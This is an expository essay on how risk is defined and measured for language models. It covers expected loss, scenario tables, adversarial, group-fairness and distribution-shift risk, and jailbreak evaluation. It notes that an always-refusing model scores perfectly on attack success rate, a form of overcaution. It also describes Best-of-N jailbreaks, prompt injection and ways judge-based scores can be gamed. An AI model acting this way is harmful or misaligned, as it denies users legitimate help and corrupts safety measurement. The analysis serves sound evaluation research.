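# Kinds of Risk in Language Models: What Current Definitions Leave Out and What a Formal Taxonomy Would Need

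## What risk means for a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and give advice, and researchers use the word "risk" for most of what can go wrong. The word could already mean an event, the cause of an event, or a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* entry, lung cancer is a risk that smokers run, smoking is itself a health risk, and the risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%. Researchers use the word in all three ways for language models too. They call a toxic reply a risk, but they also use the word for the jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that led to it and for the share of the model's replies that are toxic.

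These quantities don't all rise and fall together, so distinguishing them is more than a matter of vocabulary. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models that had a defence against one risk, such as extra training to refuse harmful requests, with the same models before the defence. They used nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, they found a statistically significant change in a risk that the defence did not target. Most of these changes were increases, a few of them by more than 100%. A data-extraction attack sometimes exposed a side effect that direct questions missed. The 77.1% depends on which defences and benchmarks they chose, and a statistically significant change can still be small. Even so, a developer who measures only the risk she set out to lower will miss these side effects.

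### Four quantities with one name

In statistics, risk is expected loss. A loss is a number for how bad one outcome is; in the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Write f for the model, X for an input, Y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss. Then

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E is the average over all the inputs the model will meet. Nobody has all those inputs, so testers average over a sample instead: a model that gets 30 of 1,000 test questions wrong has an estimated risk of 0.03. The number depends on two choices, the loss and the population of inputs, and a change in either gives the same model a different risk.

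Engineers define risk similarly, as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition entered risk analysis with an American reactor safety study in 1975, and some analysts now accept no other. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, probabilities are usually per year and damage is often in money, so risk is measured in euros per year. Machine-learning risk, by contrast, is an average per question, so a model that answers ten questions a day can have the same risk as one that answers ten million.

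Safety standards define risk in terms of harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is written for people who draft standards, defines risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and its severity, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk in almost the same words. Guide 51's definition allows probability and severity to be combined in ways other than multiplication. The probability of harm depends on more than the chance of an error. It also depends on who is exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event then occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. A wrong answer that nobody reads therefore raises the error rate without adding to the probability of harm. Definitions of harm also vary. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard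 that supports the Act, covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so a discriminatory hiring decision could count as harm under the draft but has no obvious place in Guide 51's list.

ISO (2022) has a much wider definition in its general vocabulary of risk management, ISO 31073, where risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what someone expected, good or bad. If a hospital buys an AI assistant and it saves twice the hours that managers had planned for, that surprise belongs to the hospital's risk just as a lawsuit does. The vocabulary is for risks that organisations face, and an injured patient comes into it by way of the hospital's objectives. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer the Guide 51 definition for this reason, since the risks of advanced AI fall on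 society and not only on the developer. The European draft has the same restriction: its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. For harm to users and bystanders that seems the right choice. (AIRO, a machine-readable vocabulary for AI risk, adds yet another definition.)

The last use of "risk" is specific to machine learning. A model that chooses among listed answers usually gives each one a confidence score, and the scores sum to 1. *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2023) describes a tradition of treating low confidence as high risk. If c is the score of the chosen answer, the risk is 1 − c. For a calibrated model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, 1 − c is the probability that the chosen answer is wrong. This is the statistician's expected loss for a single question.

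A model's confidence often fails to track its chance of error. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models received less and less of the patient's history. Models indicated that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with the full history, and in only 13.8% with a fifth of it. Shen and Kejriwal also object that some questions have no correct answer among the options, a problem that would remain even if calibration were perfect. The scores must sum to 1 over the options offered, so a model cannot assign any confidence to "none of these".

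### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

A definition from nuclear engineering makes it easier to see how these uses relate. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and a measure of the damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole list:

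R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

The National Research Council's *Appendix I* (2014) calls this a working definition used particularly by the nuclear power industry and its American regulator. The example below shows how it might apply to a hospital's AI assistant that nurses consult about doses. The figures are invented, and the damage scale is arbitrary, where 1 means some wasted time.

| Scenario | Probability per question | Damage |
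|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, and a pharmacist catches it | 0.009 | 1 |
| Wrong dose reaches the patient, who recovers | 0.0009 | 10 |
| Wrong dose reaches the patient and causes lasting injury | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Anything else that goes wrong | unknown | unknown |

The probabilities in the first three lines add up to 0.01, which is the error rate, or the expected loss when every error counts as 1. If each error counts according to its damage, the expected loss from these three lines, or expected damage, is 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.118. A second assistant that never does worse than waste a pharmacist's time, but does so on 11.8% of questions, would have the same expected damage and an error rate almost twelve times as high. A hospital might still reasonably prefer the second assistant, because it doesn't injure anyone.

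Kaplan and Garrick had this kind of case in mind when they rejected the definition of risk as "probability times consequence" in favor of "probability and consequence". Multiplication can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value. They replaced the single number with a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. For the first assistant, the curve falls from 0.01 at damage 1 to 0.001 at damage 10 and 0.0001 at damage 1,000. If two systems' curves cross, neither system is riskier at every level of damage. An analyst can still reduce a curve to one number if a decision requires it, but this loses much of the information.

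Kaplan and Garrick used the last line of the table to answer opponents of the 1975 reactor study, who had complained that no finite list of scenarios could cover the infinitely many ways things can go wrong. That line covers every scenario nobody had thought of. They proposed to estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario had occurred in all the years of experience so far. This works tolerably for reactors, which resemble one another and run for decades, but much less well for a language model that came out last month and that people are already using for things its developer never planned.

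Their probabilities are also degrees of belief. A man who doesn't know that someone has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox will deny that there is any risk in reaching for his mail, but a neighbour who saw it happen will disagree. On this view, two evaluators with different evidence can assign different risks to the same model without either being wrong.

Each of the other definitions captures, more or less, part of the information in such a list. Expected loss is the average of the damages, weighted by their probabilities. Guide 51 keeps the probability and damage columns, and ISO 31073 allows for gains as well as damage. A confidence score supplies at most one entry, the probability that the answer is wrong, and a nurse can't learn from it what would happen if the answer were wrong.

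### A wrong dose

Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the terms have distinct meanings in the fields they came from. The hospital assistant example shows why the distinctions matter.

The hazard is the potential source of harm: a ward on which nurses rely for doses on a system that can output a wrong one. It is there from the first day, whether or not anything goes wrong. (For Kaplan and Garrick, a hazard is the table above without its probability column.) A failure happens when a nurse asks for a dose, the right answer is 5 milligrams and the assistant outputs 50. The harm is what the drug then does to the patient, if the patient gets it. The risk combines the severity of that harm with the probability of the whole path to it:

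P(lasting injury) = P(wrong dose) × P(patient receives it, given a wrong dose) × P(lasting injury, given that the patient receives it).

With the invented figures, this is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Testing the model by itself can measure only the first factor.

A language model can fail often without causing any observed harm. Sivanathan and colleagues report on a trial of a language model as an adviser to clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The system made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Clinicians adopted the advice fully or in part in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all encounters, yet a follow-up review found no adverse outcome for any patient. This doesn't make the risk zero, since a rare and severe injury might appear only after many more encounters. Even so, Sivanathan and colleagues call the result "tail harm",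 which confuses failure with harm, a mistake Khlaaf's vocabulary is meant to prevent.

Benchmarks can measure part of a language model's risk. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 1,100 test items from real consultations between doctors and specialists, and had specialists rate how much good or harm each possible action would do. Depending on the model, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. This is much more informative than an error rate because it includes severity. But it covers only the harm that would follow if someone applied the advice directly, and doesn't include an estimate of how often someone would. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that scores from tests of what models can do are inputs to a model of risk, not its output.

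Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. An analyst who counted only false statements, such as a wrong dose, as failures would miss most of these severe errors.

### What makes a taxonomy formal

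A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with a rule for placing cases in them. A formal taxonomy must also state the variables on which its categories depend and place each case by the values of those variables, so that two people with the same record of a case put it in the same category. Each category also needs a quantity that one could, at least in principle, estimate from data.

"Overdose by a factor of ten or more" meets all of these requirements. The variables are the dose in the answer, d, and the correct dose, d*. A case belongs to the category if d is at least 10 × d*. The quantity is the probability that a question from the ward leads to such an answer. The definition could be written just as well in plain English.

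*Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026), a benchmark for governing language models, groups thirty "risk domains" into six clusters. They include jailbreaking, which is something an attacker does; overconfidence, which is a fault in the model; out-of-distribution input, which is a circumstance; and allocative harm, which is something that happens to people. If an attacker uses a jailbreak to extract a patient's address that the model memorised in training, that one event fits "Jailbreaking", "Data Extraction", "Memorization" and "PII Leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information). An analyst who added up the incidents under each heading would count it four times. Kaplan and Garrick required their categories of scenario to be mutually exclusive to prevent this kind of double counting. Such a list still helps testers check that they haven't overlooked anything, but it can't be used to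 determine how many kinds of risk there are, or whether two test results concern the same one.

Notation alone doesn't help with this. Meng and colleagues write a model's risk as a vector, R(M) = [r₁, r₂, …, rₙ], and give each of their nine entries a dataset and a scoring method, so one can estimate every entry. But they chose the entries from well-studied topics, and there is no rule for deciding whether the stolen address belongs under misuse or privacy. They acknowledge that nobody can list every possible risk and that scores on different dimensions are not comparable.

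The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" is an intermediate case. The risk has to be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on those models. These conditions exclude a lot, but whether an impact is "significant" is a matter of judgement, and the definition specifies no quantity.

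Shen and Kejriwal claimed in 2023 that "a formalism is still lacking that identifies and defines multiple types of risk", and they proposed two types, decision risk and composite risk, both about when a model should answer and when it should hold back. The claim is a single sentence in their paper's related-work section. They name research on adversarial attacks, safety and bias, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and out-of-distribution generalisation, with no citation for the first and one or two for each of the others. They don't discuss what those fields define, so readers have to reconstruct the argument for the claim from the definitions themselves.

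## What adversarial robustness, bias and out-of-distribution research define

The fields that Shen and Kejriwal name mostly start from expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], and change something about the inputs. Researchers who study adversarial attacks assume that somebody tampers with the inputs, those who study bias sort the inputs by social group, and those who study out-of-distribution generalisation draw them from a different distribution than the training data. To compare their formulas, let P be the distribution of questions the model is usually given, paired with their correct answers. Let R(f; Q) be the model's expected loss when the pairs come from any distribution Q, so that ordinary expected loss is R(f; P).

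### The three formulas

An attacker sees a question x and can replace it with any version x′ in a set A(x) of permitted changes. For an image, A(x) might contain every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from the original's. Text has no such obvious measure of closeness. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, lists several candidates, such as the number of edits or the difference in meaning. The attacker picks whichever change raises the loss most, so the formula takes a maximum for each question and then averages:

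adversarial risk = E[max ℓ(f(X′), Y)], with the maximum over all X′ in A(X).

Y is still the right answer to the original question, so the formula makes sense only if the permitted changes don't alter the right answer. Developers traditionally minimise this quantity when they train a model to withstand attacks, according to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). But Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that researchers have published numerous definitions of "adversarial risk", which differ subtly and aren't all rigorous.

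For bias, let P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ be the distributions of questions from k social groups. Each group has its own expected loss, R(f; Pᵢ). Two common summaries of these losses are the worst-group loss, which is the largest, and the gap, which is the difference between the largest and the smallest. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) classes the gap between two groups as a measure of dispersion, or how spread out a set of numbers is. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) has a variant, the largest deviation of any group from the overall level.

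All of these depend on how the tester draws the groups. Suppose a model never errs for young men or old women and errs 20% of the time for young women and old men. If the four groups are equally large, the model's error rate is 10% for men, women, the young and the old. A tester who checks sex and age separately will find no gap. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) warn of this problem in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*.

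Out-of-distribution generalisation has the simplest formula, R(f; Q), where Q is the new distribution. If each failure has a loss of 1, R(f; Q) is the probability of failure under Q, which *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) calls "out-of-distribution risk". A tester can estimate it directly from a sample of Q, but often she has no such sample because the model's future users haven't started using it yet. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) therefore uses the largest expected loss over a set of distributions that might occur.

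### One model, five numbers

Suppose a model answers questions from two groups. The first group supplies 90% of the questions, and the model gets 5% of them wrong. The second group supplies the other 10%, and the model gets 20% of them wrong. Suppose also that an attacker can turn a quarter of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

| What the tester measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
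| Average error | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% | 6.5% |
| Worst group | larger of 5% and 20% | 20% |
| Gap | 20% − 5% | 15 points |
| Error on a new, even mix of the groups | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| Error under attack | 6.5% + ¼ × 93.5% | about 29.9% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these as the model's risk. Research on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, another field on Shen and Kejriwal's list, compares the first row with the last. But every row uses the same loss function, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0. The rows differ in which questions the model faced or how the tester combined the results.

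### The largest loss over a set of distributions

There is a general formula that covers most of the table. It comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics for decisions in which even the probabilities are uncertain. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a seller should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The analyst collects all the distributions she can't rule out into an uncertainty set U, and measures the worst of them:

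worst-case expected loss = max R(f; Q), with the maximum over all Q in U.

The "optimisation" step then chooses a model that makes this number small. If U contains only P, the number is the ordinary expected loss. If U contains only one new distribution, it is the out-of-distribution loss. An analyst who doesn't know which new distribution to expect can include all the candidates in U.

For groups, let U contain every possible mix of them. A mix gives weight q₁ to the first group, q₂ to the second and so on, where the weights add up to 1. Its expected loss is

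q₁R(f; P₁) + q₂R(f; P₂) + … + qₖR(f; Pₖ).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the group with the largest loss gets all the weight. The maximum over all mixes is therefore the worst-group loss. In the example, the expected loss rises steadily from 5% to 20% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%.

The analyst can also choose a smaller set. If she thinks no group's share will more than double, the second group supplies at most 20% of questions and the worst case is 8%. That 8% is the average loss over the worst-served half of the questions, ranked by group. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives the general formula for such caps, under the name "conditional value at risk".

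Adversarial risk has the same form, although its definition puts the maximum inside the average. Let U contain every distribution that someone could produce by changing each question within its permitted set and keeping the original right answer. Under any of these distributions, the loss on each question is at most the maximum the attacker could have achieved on it, so the expected loss is at most the adversarial risk. If the attacker replaces every question with its most damaging permitted version, the result is a distribution Q* in U, and the model's expected loss on Q* is exactly the adversarial risk. The largest expected loss over U therefore equals the adversarial risk.

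Kuhn and colleagues prove this for changes up to a fixed distance, under some technical conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) has a proof for any loss that takes finitely many values, such as the 0-or-1 loss in the table.

The same form allows combinations. Zhang and colleagues take the worst mix of groups when every group is under attack. Their groups are categories of image, such as cats and cars, not groups of people. In the example, if the attack turns a quarter of the correct answers in each group into errors, the error rates become 28.75% and 40%, so the worst mix has an error rate of 40%.

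The fact that the formulas fit matters somewhat less than it might seem. Kuhn and colleagues describe a theorem from mathematical finance which shows that every measure of risk satisfying a few axioms is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. So a great many measures have this form, including some that have nothing to do with attackers or social groups. What a measure captures depends entirely on the choice of U, and the theory can't determine which future patients a hospital should worry about.

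Choosing U is also difficult in practice. If U is too large, the analyst prepares for populations that will never exist. Zhang and colleagues report that using the method directly in adversarial training is too pessimistic and often yields models no better than ordinary adversarial training. They therefore allow only mixes that are close to even.

Kostin and colleagues raise a different problem. Training data often don't determine the right set of future distributions, because several accounts of how the data arose may fit equally well but imply different sets. They therefore take a second maximum, over all the accounts that fit, which always gives a well-defined but probably pessimistic number. They also cite evidence that adversarial training gives about the same robustness as standard training when the attacks at test time differ from those in training. This is a concern for defending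 language models, since people keep inventing new ways to phrase an attack.

### Why a gap doesn't fit

The gap is the only row of the table that no uncertainty set can reproduce. Dentcheva and Tian list the axioms behind the theorem from finance, and the gap violates one of them. If every loss goes up by 10 points, a worst-case expectation also goes up by 10 points, because each of the averages in it does, but the gap does not change.

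Second, if no loss goes down, a worst-case expectation can't go down, but the gap between two groups' error rates can. When the attack raises those rates from 5% and 20% to 28.75% and 40%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 11.25. Someone who monitored only the gap would record the attack as an improvement in fairness.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that the gap between two groups can still be defined as a kind of maximum, by varying the distribution. In its example, a model predicts a favourable outcome for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the population shifts from all of the first group to all of the second, the overall rate of favourable predictions falls from 80% to 40%. The largest difference between any two such populations is 40 percentage points, which is the gap. But this maximum is over pairs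 of distributions, and it maximises a difference between two averages. Taturyan and colleagues themselves distinguish their approach from distributionally robust optimisation.

A gap can enter a worst case as a penalty, however. In one of the measures that Dentcheva and Tian use, the analyst adds a term for inequality to the average. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, it comes to

average loss + κ × p₁ × p₂ × gap,

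where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much inequality matters. With κ = 1, the model in the example scores 6.5% + 0.9 × 0.1 × 15 points = 7.85%. That is exactly its expected loss in a population where the second group supplies 19% of the questions, so this measure does correspond to an uncertainty set. It works because the penalty is small enough that harming the better-served group never improves the score.

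*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) describes a broader practice of this kind, in which developers train on a measure that gives extra weight to high losses. This can make performance more equal across groups even when nobody knows which group each person belongs to. That may be enough for training, but a regulator who asks whether two groups get equally good answers needs to know the gap in performance between them, which a worst-case loss doesn't measure.

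### The argument behind the 2023 claim

With the definitions on the table, one can reconstruct an argument for Shen and Kejriwal's claim that nobody had a formalism for multiple types of risk:

1. A kind of risk needs its own account of what counts as a loss.
2. Research on attacks, bias and distribution shift varies the inputs and keeps the loss.
3. This research assumes that the model always answers, so it has no place for mistakes about when to answer.

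If all of this is right, the existing fields measure one kind of risk, the risk of a wrong answer, under several conditions. A definition that also counts answering or abstaining at the wrong time as an error would then add something new. The third premise is the closest to what Shen and Kejriwal write, which is that most systems decide to answer by default, an assumption they call "risk-ignorant". They repeat the claim in the same words in a longer paper, *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (2024).

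### Whether a kind of risk needs its own loss

Premise 1 is disputable. Insurers measure both fire and flood damage in money, but they treat the two as different risks because the damage comes from different sources. One could classify a language model's risks in the same way, by whether a question comes from an attacker, a badly served group or a new population. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, is divided along roughly these lines, into perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks.

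The source of the inputs also matters for what a developer should do. An attacker will study a new defence and look for a way round it, whereas patients at a new hospital won't. And the quantities are different enough for mathematicians to prove relations between them. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* shows that

out-of-distribution risk ≤ adversarial risk + m/r,

where r is the furthest an attacker can move an input and m is a bound on how far the shift moves inputs on average. The reasoning is short. If inputs move by m on average, at most a fraction m/r of them can move further than r. The adversarial risk already covers the inputs that move less than that, and the bound treats all the rest as failures. If m is a tenth of r, a model with an adversarial risk of 29.9% has an out-of-distribution risk of at most 39.9%.

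Counting this way is difficult because the sources overlap. An attacker might discover that a model's safety training works badly in a minority dialect and write requests in it. Those requests are adversarial, involve a difference between groups, and may well be unlike the training data. A formal taxonomy would need a rule for such cases. It could record the source, the group and the novelty of the input as three separate variables, but any failure would then have a value for each variable, so they would no longer define three kinds of failure.

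So premise 1 is a convention about how to use the word "kind". It's reasonable, because the loss is the part of the definition that specifies what has gone wrong. But anyone who prefers to sort risks by origin can reject it, and then the rest of the argument fails.

### Whether the fields keep the loss

If one accepts the convention, Premise 2 is true of the three formulas in their standard form, as the table illustrates. However, researchers in these fields also use other definitions.

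Demographic parity is a well-known one from research on bias. A model satisfies it if it gives favourable predictions to every group at the same rate. As Taturyan and colleagues write it, for two groups the condition is

P(f(X) = 1 | first group) = P(f(X) = 1 | second group).

The definition of demographic parity doesn't include the right answer Y. Suppose a model predicts who will repay a loan, and that 80% of one group and 40% of another would repay. A perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so its expected loss and its gap in error rates are both zero. It still violates demographic parity by 40 points. Whether that disparity is unjust is a hard question, but it isn't prediction error.

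Some other fairness criteria depend on the right answer. Equalized odds requires that groups have the same rate of favourable predictions among people who merit one, and the same rate among people who don't. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) measures violations by the larger of the two differences in rates between groups. Even this criterion separates two kinds of error that a plain error rate adds together.

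Stereotyping is further still from prediction error. If a model writes a hundred stories about nurses and every nurse is a woman, no single story is wrong, and there is no correct story to compare it with. (Papers on bias in language models often don't define the word at all.)

Definitions of robustness vary too. One of Maloyan's measures is the probability that a model's decision stays the same under every small change to the input. This measure counts only inconsistency as a loss, so a model that recommends 5 milligrams in reply to every question would get a perfect score, even if that dose were wrong. Taturyan and colleagues prove that individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions, also amounts to stability under small changes to a person's data.

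Jailbreaking is the clearest exception. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the usual measure, the attack success rate, as the fraction of adversarial prompts that get a harmful response. The loss is still 0 or 1, but it is 1 when the response is harmful rather than when it is incorrect, so instructions for making a poison count as a failure because they are accurate.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* also proposes a measure that depends on the replies a model might have given. Language models usually choose each next word with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many replies. In one of the paper's examples, always choosing the most likely next word produces a harmless reply, but the chance of reaching harmful text within a limited set of continuations is 0.28. Two models with the same attack success rate can differ on this measure.

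Some recent work on robustness goes further and drops the 0-or-1 loss. Maloyan defines the risk of an attack as

risk = P(the attack produces a bad output) × severity,

and robustness as 1 minus the largest such risk among the attacks considered, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1. Take two attacks on a hospital assistant, with invented numbers. One makes it insult the user, succeeds 60% of the time and has severity 0.05, so its risk is 0.03. The other makes it recommend ten times the right dose, succeeds 5% of the time and has severity 0.9, so its risk is 0.045. By success rate the insult is twelve times worse, and by Maloyan's definition the overdose is worse.

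The definition changes what counts as a loss, though crudely. It assigns severity to the attack as a whole, so an overdose that a pharmacist catches counts the same as one that kills. It also multiplies probability by consequence, so Kaplan and Garrick's objection applies. Others keep the two factors separate. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which compares jailbreaks on four models that accept more than text, analyzes success rates separately from the severity of harm. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of more severe harm were 9.6 times as high for Pixtral Large and 1.3 times as high for GPT-5.

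Demographic parity can be used as evidence against what Shen and Kejriwal wrote in 2023, since it was a standard definition well before then. Maloyan's thesis and this comparison both appeared after 2023, which is too late for them to be used this way.

### Whether the model has to answer

Premise 3 is correct for the three formulas, in which f(X) is always an answer and the loss compares it with the correct one. A tester could treat "I don't know" as another output, but she would have to choose its loss herself, because the formulas don't define one.

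The premise doesn't hold for jailbreaks, where the model is right to decline a harmful request and developers train it to do so. But the attack success rate doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it should have answered. A model that refused every request would be useless, yet it would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

There were also earlier definitions of risk for models that may decline. Shen and Kejriwal cite one in the 2024 paper:

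E[ℓ(ŷ′, y) × dr],

where ŷ′ is the model's answer, y is the right one, and dr is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Multiplying by dr removes the loss from every question on which the model stays silent. So this formula, too, has no penalty for withholding a correct answer. Other researchers had studied selective answering under distribution shift before 2023. What seems to be missing from all of this is a loss for both mistakes, answering when one shouldn't and abstaining when one should have answered, and that is a much smaller omission than the lack of any formalism for multiple types of risk.

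### How much of the claim survives

These fields have exact definitions of different risks, so the claim is false if it means that they lack them. Adversarial risk, worst-group loss and out-of-distribution risk each have a formula, and researchers can estimate them from data once they have specified the permitted changes, the groups or the new population. Even by the strict standard of premise 1, the fields had more than one kind of loss by 2023, because a model can violate demographic parity without giving a wrong answer.

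The claim is more defensible if read literally, as saying that no single formalism identifies and defines the various types of risk. Of the candidates here, distributionally robust optimisation comes closest to doing so. It shows that three definitions developed separately differ only in their uncertainty sets. But the analyst has to supply the loss function, so the theory doesn't determine whether a wrong dose, an insult and an unequal rate of loans belong to one kind of risk or three. It also can't express a gap between groups, and it has no rule for classifying an attack written in a minority dialect.

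## Why those definitions loosen when a model writes free text

Most of these formulas came from work on classifiers, programs that pick one label from a fixed list. If a classifier sorts photographs of moles into "benign" and "malignant", each photograph has a right answer, anyone can compute the loss, and the developers can search the training set to check whether a photograph is new. A hospital assistant that writes a paragraph about a dose is harder to score. The paragraph might give the right number but no warning about kidney disease, and somebody has to decide whether that is an error. The assistant also learned from much of the web, so it is hard to tell which questions are new to it.

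This doesn't make the formulas wrong, but some of their terms no longer have an obvious value.

### Attacks without limits

Adversarial risk, the average of the worst losses an attacker can cause, depends on the set A(x) of permitted versions of each input x. In image research, A(x) is often the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 8/255 of its range, and the loss is 1 if the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for language models, neither the permitted attacks nor the criterion for a successful one is well specified. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached much the same view in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

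The limit on pixel changes ensures that altering an image doesn't change its correct label. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". A jailbreak aims for a reply that the model should never give, whatever the prompt, so the prompt doesn't need to stay close to an original. Researchers therefore usually let attackers write any text, and some also let them retrain the model.

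If A(x) contains every possible prompt and the loss depends only on the reply, the maximum is the same for every x, so averaging over questions changes nothing. Adversarial risk is then 1 if any prompt produces a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, so it is the same for a model that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails every time. Some prompts also shouldn't count. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text he has just typed in. The model complies, but the user learns nothing, and no agreed rule excludes such cases.

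The loss causes trouble too. Schwinn and colleagues define robustness by the largest change an attacker can cause in the output:

max d(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all permitted x′.

For a classifier, the distance d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. A language model's output is a probability distribution over replies of any length, and the usual distances between texts don't measure differences in meaning. "Give 5 mg" and "Give 50 mg" differ by one character, while two correct answers may have few words in common. People also disagree about which replies are harmful. A model may also agree to a dangerous request and then write useless instructions.

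Even the maximum is hard to find for a language model. An attacker on an image classifier can calculate which small changes to the image raise the loss. Text can only change by whole words or characters, which makes that calculation harder, and human attackers still did better than automated ones when these papers appeared. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no attack would work.

This problem is less severe for some attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. If the instruction is to send an email, a tester can check whether the model sent it. Rando and colleagues accept that success is often clear in such cases, although the set of possible attacks is still unlimited.

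### Results that depend on the judge

Nobody can read every reply in a large test, so testers usually have another language model judge whether each one is harmful. "Harmful" then means whatever the judge flags. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer who runs the tested model's output through a filter similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score, even if both miss the same harmful replies.

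*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is an audit of such judges. The researchers attacked four open-weight models in five ways, using 100 harmful requests. Human labellers checked 6,642 of the replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and found accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time about one model's replies to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the time about another's.

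These figures understate how well the judges would do on all replies, because the sample leaves out those the first judge passed as safe, which were mostly plain refusals. But the flagged replies are counted as successes in an attack success rate, so errors on them matter a great deal.

They matter most for attacks that try many times. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

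1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99%. On paper, the attack would almost always succeed against a model that never wrote anything harmful. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, and the lowest afterwards.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a way to restore the missing terms by defining a threat model with three parts: a criterion s, which is 1 if a reply really is undesirable; a distribution of harmful requests; and the conditions under which the attacker works. They aim to measure the probability that an attack succeeds according to s. The judge is only a stand-in for s, and the measured success rate is an estimate of that probability.

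On this account, two success rates are comparable if both are good estimates of comparable quantities, which they often aren't. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a success rate of 1% if the tester allows one attempt, and about 40% if she allows fifty independent attempts.

Someone still has to choose s, and a precise choice can be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition would qualify as a category in a formal taxonomy, even though it has nothing to do with safety.

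### Bias against whom, and in what

To compare expected losses between groups, a tester needs a loss and a way to assign questions to groups. With free text, the groups could be made up of the people who write to the model or the people it writes about. A model might treat its users equally and still insult a third party.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made the best-known complaint about this in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers used the word for very different things. "Racial bias" could describe a system that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, one that rated the emotion in a sentence differently depending on the name in it, or one that scored tweets in African American English as more offensive. Only the last is clearly about how a system treats the people who wrote the text.

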